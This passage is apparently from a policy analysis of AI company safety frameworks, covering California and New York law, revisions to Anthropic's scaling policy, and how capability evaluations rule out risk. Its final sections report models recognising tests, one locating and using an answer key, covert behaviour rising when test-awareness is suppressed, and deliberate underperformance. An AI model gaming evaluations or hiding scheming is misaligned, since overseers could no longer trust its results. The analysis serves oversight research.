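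In *When Does Transparency Improve Performance?* (2019), Honig, Lall and Parks studied 23,000 aid projects and the policies that give outsiders a right to request information from aid agencies. They argue that these policies improve performance only if officials cannot avoid complying. Honig's case for trusting field staff therefore doesn't imply that they should work without oversight.

The reply is strong against managers who choose their goals after seeing the results, but weaker when managers also write the targets. A contractor that sets a target it is sure to meet has guaranteed itself a favourable verdict before the work begins, and fixing the target in advance only makes that verdict look more objective.

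### Which tasks suit fixed targets

Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* sorts projects by how well an agency can measure useful results and how predictable the surroundings are. Oxfam's *Book Review* explains that logframes work best for some of these combinations and other approaches work best for the rest. Fixed targets suit vaccination in a stable country because the agency can measure useful results well and the surroundings are predictable.

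Even a target for outputs can be informative if earlier research has established what the outputs achieve. Gasper gives the example of iodine supplements for women in areas where many people lack iodine. If trials in one district have shown that the supplements save children's lives, a programme in the next district need only show that it reached the women. Trying to measure its effect on child deaths would add little, because many other things affect them. USAID had no comparable evidence that a day's training would improve a South African municipality, so its attendance figures were much less informative.

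If the result is measurable but nobody knows the best way to achieve it, the funder can specify the result and leave the method open. Grady takes this approach to voter turnout, and it would also suit prompt help for newborns. The health service could drop courses, try practice sessions or buy equipment, and the funder would still know whether more babies got help.

The case against targets is strongest for work such as reforming a civil service in an unstable country, where useful results are hard to measure and plans soon go out of date. People can still be accountable for such work if they have to explain their decisions. Honig describes how Ruth Levine, a director at the Hewlett Foundation, assessed staff who chose which projects to fund. She looked mainly at how well they had thought through the risks and possibilities, and treated numbers as one input. This approach requires a manager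 who knows the subject and has time to ask questions, and a parliament overseeing hundreds of projects lacks both the knowledge and the time.

Preventing rare disasters is harder still, because a good record may be due to luck. The Nimrod would have met a target of no fatal fires in almost all of its 30 years in service. A target for completing the safety case was no better, since an incomplete analysis could satisfy it. For a task like this, managers need to answer to someone who understands the system, can examine the reasoning and has nothing to gain from approving it.

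## Safety frameworks written by the companies they bind

AI companies write safety frameworks to prevent disasters that are rare and hard to measure, and fixed targets are least suited to this kind of work. The companies began writing these frameworks before anyone required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar documents. California, New York and the European Union have since made rules about the frameworks, but all three let each company decide much of what its own contains.

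### What the laws leave to the company

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its fullest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The bill text (California Legislature) requires each of them to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that developers must be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state does not set those thresholds, but it does define catastrophic risk, roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers must also update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

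California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish the framework or to report a serious incident, according to the law firm Steptoe. The attorney general can also act against a company that does not follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue limit, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An analysis for the California Legislature lists late amendments that lowered the maximum from $10 million, excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and made assessments confidential for models used only inside a company. A committee of the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

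New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In March 2026 the state amended it to bring it closer to California's law, adopting the same revenue test and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The final version dropped the outside audits in earlier drafts but kept a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). As in California, a company must explain its own approach to setting thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Polk. But a new state office can make rules under the act, so New York could later specify more of what a framework must contain.

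The EU's code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission describes it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the act. The code names several risks that every signatory must assess, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it must define measurable risk levels in advance so that it cannot adjust its tolerance just before a release. According to the law firm BCLP, a company must also send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market and assess its framework at least every 12 months. The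 act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In all three places, therefore, the company influences its own target, which is the first premise of the argument about easy targets. The third premise, that the overseer does not check how difficult the target was, fits California best. The state's attorney general can compare a company's conduct with its framework, but the law gives no standard for judging whether a threshold is too high. In the EU, the term "state-of-the-art" gives the AI Office grounds to ask whether other companies do better. The premise that the overseer also gains from a pass looks weakest for safety frameworks. Aid officials often helped design the projects they reviewed, whereas an attorney general had no part in building the model and might gain from suing.

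A good reason to let companies write the first draft is that they know far more about their models than legislators do, and the models change quickly. In a post explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalls that language models were essentially chat programs in September 2023. By early 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. If a legislature had set detailed thresholds in 2023, they would probably have covered the wrong abilities.

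### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose a company can promise to test its models "every three months" or "regularly". If it has a 10% chance of missing a three-month deadline, and a miss could cost $1 million, the precise promise has an expected cost of up to $100,000 per deadline. The vague promise costs almost nothing, because nobody could show that the company had broken it. SB 53 offers no reward for precision that would offset this cost. But readers learn very little from the word "regularly", since a careless company could say the same.

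Something close to this happened to Anthropic before any law applied. The first version of its policy required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company reviewed its record and found four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round three days late and had replaced some of the specified test tasks without changing the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests were not designed to show, as the policy required, that the model was at least a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe. It extended the interval to six months, removed the sixfold margin and rewrote the ambiguous rule about tasks. It left the standard unchanged only for the missing techniques, where it began to track its gaps.

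So three of the four shortfalls ended with a change to the rule. Anthropic gave plausible reasons for the changes, though an observer could see them as a company loosening rules it had failed to meet. It said that the short interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody knew how to measure a sixfold margin with confidence. A precise rule can be a bad one, as aid workers found with lock-frames. Anthropic also deserves credit for disclosing the three days. If each shortfall had exposed it to a $1 million penalty, the company would have had less reason to publish them and more reason to promise tests "regularly".

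### When a distant threshold comes close

Complying with a threshold can be easy for years and then become expensive. In the invented framework, the company promises not to release any chatbot that at least halves the number of serious errors in the volunteer study until a filter is in place. Suppose that its first three chatbots reduce errors by 5%, 15% and 35%. The company keeps its promise each year without doing anything, and readers learn little because nobody thought those chatbots were close to the threshold. The fourth reduces errors by 60%. The company can now delay the release and build the filter, move the cut-off to a 75% reduction, or replace the number with "substantial help, in the judgement of our experts".

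If the company chooses either of the last two, its compliance record stays perfect, and the weakening appears only when successive versions of the framework are compared. This is the reverse of the problem with the nurses' target, which becomes easier to meet as the health service improves. Better models make it harder to stay below a threshold, so a company that began with a demanding one would feel the pressure later, just when the threshold finally became informative.

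A company may also rewrite its safety framework because it has learned something. It might have discovered that volunteers who make few errors on paper still fail in the laboratory, which would mean that a 50% cut-off had been too low all along. Timing helps distinguish learning from an attempt to avoid the rules, since a company that is only learning can be expected to sometimes change its rules long before they restrict it, and sometimes make a rule stricter just as it begins to apply.

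### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and has published reasons for most of the changes. The table lists the main changes, taken mostly from the log at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The third column is a judgement, because Anthropic does not label its changes as stricter or looser.

| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
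|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months, up from three | Looser | The short interval led to rushed work |
| October 2024 | A general case that a model is far from the threshold replaces tests named in advance | Vaguer | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| October 2024 | The ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer triggers stricter safeguards | Looser | Such a model would not need them |
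| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI development | Stricter | Progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risks |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter | To clarify when stronger safeguards are necessary |
| March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main risk |
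| February 2026 | Some safeguards for very capable models become recommendations to the industry | Looser | One company cannot control the total risk |
| February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Stricter | An earlier report of this kind had been useful |
| April 2026 | The trust that helps choose Anthropic's board can request an outside review | Stricter | None in the log |
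| July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research | Looser | The old wording did not match the danger Anthropic had in mind |

The policy became stricter in some ways and looser in others. Although the new threshold for AI development looked remote in 2024, by early 2026 it was hard to rule out that models had reached it, and it became the most contested part of the policy. But most of the looser changes affect things Anthropic already had to do, or would soon have had to do, while several of the stricter ones add reports and reviews.

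The May 2025 change best fits the prediction about timing. That month, Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, and also stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. Its reason is sensible given the threat it had in mind, in which many people get dangerous help from a chatbot. They would probably do this by tricking the public product, and hardly any would need a stolen copy. The argument would be more reassuring if Anthropic had made it a year earlier, when it had nothing to gain or lose by it.

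### The third version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to release or keep a model only if its abilities were far enough from the existing thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the higher thresholds, the new version recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

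Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had become ambiguous, since its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but nobody could show that they were dangerous. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it had planned looked impossible for one company, and it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

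Anthropic considered keeping its old commitment and defining its higher safety levels "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve". It decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy, and abandoned the commitment instead. A commitment that any company could meet would have offered about as much protection as an abandoned one, but it would also have produced a series of favourable reports that readers might have believed. Abandoning the commitment at least left a visible gap between what Anthropic does and what it thinks safety requires, which the new policy obliges it to discuss in its risk reports.

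The new policy contains some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will match their precautions. These promises are demanding but easy to keep, because the conditions will seldom hold. Anthropic concedes in the policy that in many cases it will not know enough about its competitors to tell whether they do.

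Fortune (2026), citing Time magazine, reported that Anthropic had scrapped the central commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The change did not breach the policy's text, because Anthropic had always been free to revise it, and earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Mowshowitz's complaint is about people who joined or supported the company because of what they took the policy to mean, and Anthropic's right to revise the policy does not resolve that complaint. That right also shows how little a framework can bind a company that is able to amend it.

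### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made Anthropic's argument about competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision publicly. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other companies did. All three companies thus made their promises partly conditional on one another. The reasoning is respectable, but readers can no longer predict what a company will do from its framework alone.

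In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle the subject through other policies. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Competitive pressure alone does not explain what they did, because if models had become too persuasive to stay comfortably below a threshold, both companies would have had a reason to drop the subject.

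In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without required safeguards. The group said the framework required models with high cybersecurity ability to have safeguards against acting against their operators' wishes. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Since SB 53 makes a company answerable for following its framework, whether OpenAI had broken the law could have depended on how a regulator interpreted one phrase that OpenAI itself wrote.

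### One document for the law and one for ambition

Anthropic now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic says it did not design the policy to be comprehensive. The two documents define "catastrophic risk" differently. The voluntary policy uses the term in its ordinary sense, for harms such as threats to human existence. The compliance framework has to use California's definition, which an incident with 51 deaths could meet. It also covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold of its own.

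A company with separate voluntary and legal safety frameworks could make modest promises in the legal one and put its ambitions in the other, where no court would enforce them. In February 2026, Anthropic turned commitments into recommendations in its better-known framework, while California's penalties presumably apply to the other one. Some charities in developing countries similarly kept one set of goals for themselves and another for their funders, though Anthropic publishes both of its frameworks.

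Letting companies write their own safety frameworks may be a good arrangement, because an organisation is more willing to set an ambitious goal if missing it has few consequences. Anthropic's policy now requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable. It publicly grades its own progress on them. A company that risked a fine for each missed goal would probably choose easier ones. Anthropic also says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it has failed to reach it. It keeps its old goals online, so outsiders can check whether they have been weakened.

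### Ten commitments sorted by type

The three categories from the World Bank study of environmental projects also fit a safety framework. Form covers what exists, action covers what the company does, and function covers what results. The table sorts ten commitments and plans from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy into these categories. It is only an illustration, because choosing a different ten would give different totals.

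| Commitment or plan | Type |
|---|---|
| Keep a member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy | Form |
| Maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap | Form |
| Maintain a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously | Form |
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Action |
| Share the full report with at least 200 employees | Action |
| Commission an outside review of procedures about once a year | Action |
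| Regularly brief the trust that helps choose the board | Action |
| Record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats in the records | Action |
| Keep filters for dangerous requests at least as robust as the first generation | Function |
| Find ways past the company's safeguards better than the participants in its public reward programme do | Function |

A company whose models were dangerous could still meet eight of these ten. Those eight can still be useful. The public might learn of a problem through an anonymous channel, and 200 employees who have read the full report can object if the published version omits something important. Calling the twice-yearly public risk report an "action" may also understate its value, because its contents can be informative even if the fact that the company published it is not.

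A commitment's type also does not determine how hard it is to meet. The ninth concerns results, but it compares today's filters with the first generation, which a company should be able to match after more than a year of improvements. The tenth was harder. When Anthropic set an early version of this goal in February 2026, it said it had only "moderate confidence" of success by January 2027, according to its archive of *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026). It reached the goal in October 2026, after building an automated system for attacking its own filters and comparing the results with what participants had found between April and September. Anthropic made the comparison itself, so readers depend on its honesty. But when a company states its chance of success beforehand, readers can judge whether the target was easy, which they could not do from any of the World Bank's ratings.

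### Safeguards before a threshold was crossed

In two cases, the vagueness of Anthropic's safety framework led the company to be more cautious than the text strictly demanded. In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether its newest models had passed the threshold for biological weapons, and it applied the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated research. Reaching that threshold would have required a written case about the risk that the model might pursue aims of its own. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage, because it found the threshold increasingly difficult to rule out and its own assessments more subjective than it would have liked.

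Companies have also limited what they release. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with guardrails that pass sensitive requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios's *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers in September 2026 that the safeguards on its model Astra might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work. Restrictions like these annoy paying customers, so they are better evidence of concern about risk than another document would be. However, companies could also restrict their models because they fear lawsuits or a scandal before a stock market listing.

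The same article reported that Anthropic's new models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interventions in cybersecurity. These percentages alone don't show whether the filters became more accurate or looser. A more accurate filter would reduce interventions this much without letting more dangerous requests through, and so would a looser one if most of the blocked requests had been harmless.

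A safeguard also does not always work as the company believes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, points out that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had not noticed for eleven months. The company had promised to maintain these protections and apparently thought it was doing so. A review that checked only whether Anthropic had filters would probably have found nothing wrong.

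### The threshold for automated research

The effect of rising capability is clearest in the threshold for AI that does AI research. The danger is that AI could improve AI so quickly that people would have no time to deal with the risks. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets it if it sees or expects progress at twice the rate it would have had without much help from AI. For example, if a year of progress without that help would multiply effective computing power by 9, a year at twice the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

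Anthropic reworded this test twice within five months of introducing it. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of AI itself. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant, even if AI was making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. If good ideas became so scarce that progress without AI would halve, and AI doubled it back to its earlier rate, the company would depend heavily on AI for its research but remain below the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of a process that speeds itself up, which had proved difficult to define.

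The July version took effect a week before the date that Anthropic's next risk report covered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed the revised threshold among the changes to the policy and concluded that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

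The measurement was nowhere near precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's main estimate for the year to October was about 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 from uncertainty in the models' scores alone. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have argued for a long time that it hadn't crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read only the public version of METR's assessment and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

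In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expected companies to act if a model was obviously dangerous without technically crossing a threshold. The first prediction did not hold over the next few months. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, as the policy allows. It could easily have waited, because only a day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

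Anthropic's admission that it had crossed the threshold is the strongest evidence against the view that companies will always rewrite a threshold to stay below it. Other pressures may have contributed to the admission. METR had published its review five days before, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to warn investors about future risks. Crossing the threshold also had fewer consequences for Anthropic than it might have had under the old policy, which had attached required safeguards to a similar threshold. Under the new policy, the company has to arrange an outside review whenever a report on such models leaves out important information, and it has plans for better security and closer monitoring of its own research. It has to delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they all have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. World Bank staff were less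 candid when more depended on a rating. If AI companies treat thresholds the same way, Anthropic may have found it easier to admit crossing this one because so little followed automatically.

Outsiders cannot readily check the judgement either way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR also could not discuss the forecasts for future models, on which Anthropic based its announcement five days later.

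## What published AI evaluations can still show

Most of the abilities that safety frameworks cover, including the ability to speed up AI research, are hard to measure. AI companies publish their measurements mainly in system cards, which come out with each new model, and some also publish risk reports on all their models. A company that wants to release a model hopes its tests will rule out the risks in its framework.

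### How a test rules out a risk

Ruling out a risk takes five steps. The invented study, in which 100 volunteers plan a laboratory procedure with a chatbot or a search engine, shows how each of them can go wrong:

| Step | In the volunteer study | How the result can become empty |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a task | Planning a difficult but harmless procedure | Even a dangerous chatbot would fail the task, or every current chatbot succeeds at it |
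| Set a threshold | Half as many serious errors with the chatbot | The company picks the cut-off after seeing the results |
| Elicit | Volunteers get practice, enough time and a chatbot that does not refuse | The chatbot refuses, or the volunteers use it badly |
| Measure | Biologists count the errors without knowing who wrote each plan | There are too few volunteers to tell a real difference from chance |
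| Conclude | Below the cut-off, the company infers that the chatbot would not help to make a weapon | The company explains away a high score, or reads too much into a low one |

Weak elicitation is especially worrying because its errors favour the company. Clumsy users can make a dangerous chatbot look harmless, but are very unlikely to do the reverse. Suppose the chatbot reduces errors by 60% for volunteers who have practised for a day, but by only 30% for those with ten minutes of practice. If the company tested only the second group, it could truthfully report that the chatbot stayed below the threshold.

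If the company had announced no threshold and the study found a 45% reduction, the company could call the help "modest". It could probably have said the same about a 55% reduction, so readers would learn something from the number but nothing from the company's verdict.

The choice of task also depends on a theory about what stops people from making weapons. Many experts point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge this theory with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They argue that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One bomb-maker's case does not prove that the theory also fails for viruses, but a company that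 counts on tacit knowledge as a barrier should at least test whether a chatbot can help people overcome it.

Even a well-run test can usually give evidence that a model is safe, but not that it is dangerous. Making a weapon requires planning a procedure, but planning alone is not enough, so a chatbot that cannot help with planning is probably safe, while one that can help may or may not be dangerous. When models start to do well on such a test, the company can no longer use it as a quick way to gain confidence and has to turn to slower tests or to safeguards.

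### Biology tests on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic had reached this point by the time it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Its framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new ones. The first three tests in the table concern CB-1, the next two CB-2, and the last two both.

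| Test | Stated benchmark | Result | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | A score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | The model may have reached CB-1 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 | The model may have reached CB-1 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' checks | All criteria met for all ten pathogens | All criteria met for one | The model evades some checks, but not reliably |
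| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Better than 75% of 57 specialists; better than the best of them | Exceeded the first benchmark; one attempt beat the best specialist at prediction | The model matches top specialists on this task |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | Exceeded | An early sign, but not sufficient for CB-2 |
| Experts plan attacks with the model | None; experts rate its help from 0 to 4 | Biologists' median was 2; one of three chemists gave it 0 | About as helpful as the previous model |
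| Five teams plan a defence against a crop disease | None | Graders could not reliably tell specialists from generalists | Generalists largely make up for their lack of expertise |

Anthropic had already used the three CB-1 tests on other models and kept its RNA benchmarks consistent with earlier system cards, so it did not invent those benchmarks to suit the results. But none of the benchmarks was a threshold for CB-2. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the first benchmark on both automated tests for new weapons, but Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, because it regards these tests as "necessary but insufficient".

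The conclusion therefore rests mostly on the opinions of people who worked with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, went along with poor plans, sometimes misrepresented earlier research and gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading specialist. On the expert rating scale, a 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert, which is an implicit cut-off. No expert has yet given any model a 4, but Anthropic did not state how many would have to give one before it changed its conclusion.

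The crop exercise is harder to interpret because all five teams used the model, so it cannot show how much the model contributed. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three consisted of general microbiologists. The best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, but this may not be because the model made up for their lack of specialist expertise. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but their opinions are weaker evidence than results from a team that attempted it without the model.

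Anthropic ran a similar exercise for its next model, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. A 3 would have been much more reassuring if Anthropic had announced beforehand that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 would count as reaching the threshold.

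Elicitation is a further weakness. Participants generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had not trained to refuse, because refusals would have spoiled some of the tests. Anthropic suspects that the model's faults were somewhat worse in that version. Since those faults are its main reason for ruling out CB-2, the released model may be more capable than the evidence suggests. Anthropic found similar faults in the released model but said the problem modestly reduced its confidence.

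### Tests that models have outgrown

The virology questions no longer help distinguish between leading models. Anthropic's three most recent models at the time all scored about two and a half times the experts' average. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 went from slightly below Opus 5 to slightly above it, and the company did not consider the difference meaningful. A far more dangerous future model might get a similar score.

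Mythos 5.1 fell short of the lowest benchmark on only one of the five automated tests, the DNA test, and Anthropic plans to drop that test. The company doubts that the scores show whether a design would work in a real laboratory, because the automatic grader may reject valid designs and accept useless ones. An organisation that cared only about a good report would have kept the test, because it was the only one whose result still looked reassuring.

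Some testers rebuild a test when it becomes too easy for models. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. A better model could still score noticeably higher on the rebuilt version. But testers will have to keep replacing the flaws, and scores from different versions are hard to compare.

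Replacing tests is harder for automated research, because the ability to be measured is doing the work of a whole research department over several months. By August 2026, Anthropic's most concrete tests in this area no longer distinguished between models, which was one reason it was less confident in its assessment than before. It now relies on the broader judgements that its threshold for automated research requires. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave a broadly similar finding for Google, that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating it from end to end. These judgements are probably closer to the real question than a test of short programming tasks, though harder to check.

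### What companies rely on when they cannot rule a risk out

Anthropic does not claim to have ruled out CB-1 and, as in May 2025, applies safeguards without waiting for proof. It relies on filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may bypass them, payments to people who report ways around them, and protection against theft. It considers the remaining risk low but not negligible.

Its position on CB-2 has moved in the same direction. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called its conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It restricted access to some kinds of biological research on both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it concluded that neither had reached the threshold. This caution is welcome, but a reader could not have predicted it from the threshold.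 *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies now make many decisions in this grey area, and proposes warning levels that would apply before a model reaches a threshold.

Other companies have made similar admissions. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta wrote that tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology, but concluded that safeguards brought the risk down to moderate or lower. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. By the release in September 2026, OpenAI had stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding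 each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and, according to its *Path to Astra*, planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first.

Once a company concedes that a model may be dangerous, readers need evidence about the model's safeguards more than about its abilities, and this evidence can be more straightforward. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model correctly answered 99% of safe biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best models on the same test refuse more than 90% of high-risk questions. The result shows a specific weakness, and OpenAI could repeat the test to check whether it had fixed the problem. But high-risk questions are not all equally dangerous, so the refusal rate does not show how much the model's answers to the remaining third would help an attacker.

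### Models that recognise a test

All these results rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this is not always true. In one case, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a test of web research called BrowseComp. The model inferred from the unusually specific questions that it was taking a test, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it, so its score no longer measured only how well it could research a question.

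Models do not always say when they have recognised a test. In one of Anthropic's alignment tests, which examine how a model is inclined to behave, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts. Anthropic also examined models' internal workings and found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a programming test and 16% of a test that involved destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The 9% and the 26% come from different tests, so comparing them does not reveal exactly how often models recognise a test without saying so. Recognising a test also does not necessarily change what a model does.

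OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, experimented with models that sometimes acted covertly. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about whether they were being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. A low rate of covert behaviour in a test could therefore be partly due to the model noticing the test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test cases, made by a company that has promised a rate of no more than 10% in ordinary use. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, and the company has broken its promise even though the model passed. Running more tests of the same kind would only estimate the 5% rate more precisely. To detect the difference, a tester has to compare the model's behaviour on the same tasks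 in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use.

This problem affects reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model that writes a working attack during a test can write one, whatever it believed about its situation, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have held back. Companies evidently know about the problem, though admitting it does not make a reassuring result more informative. In its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

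### What outside reviewers found in the reports

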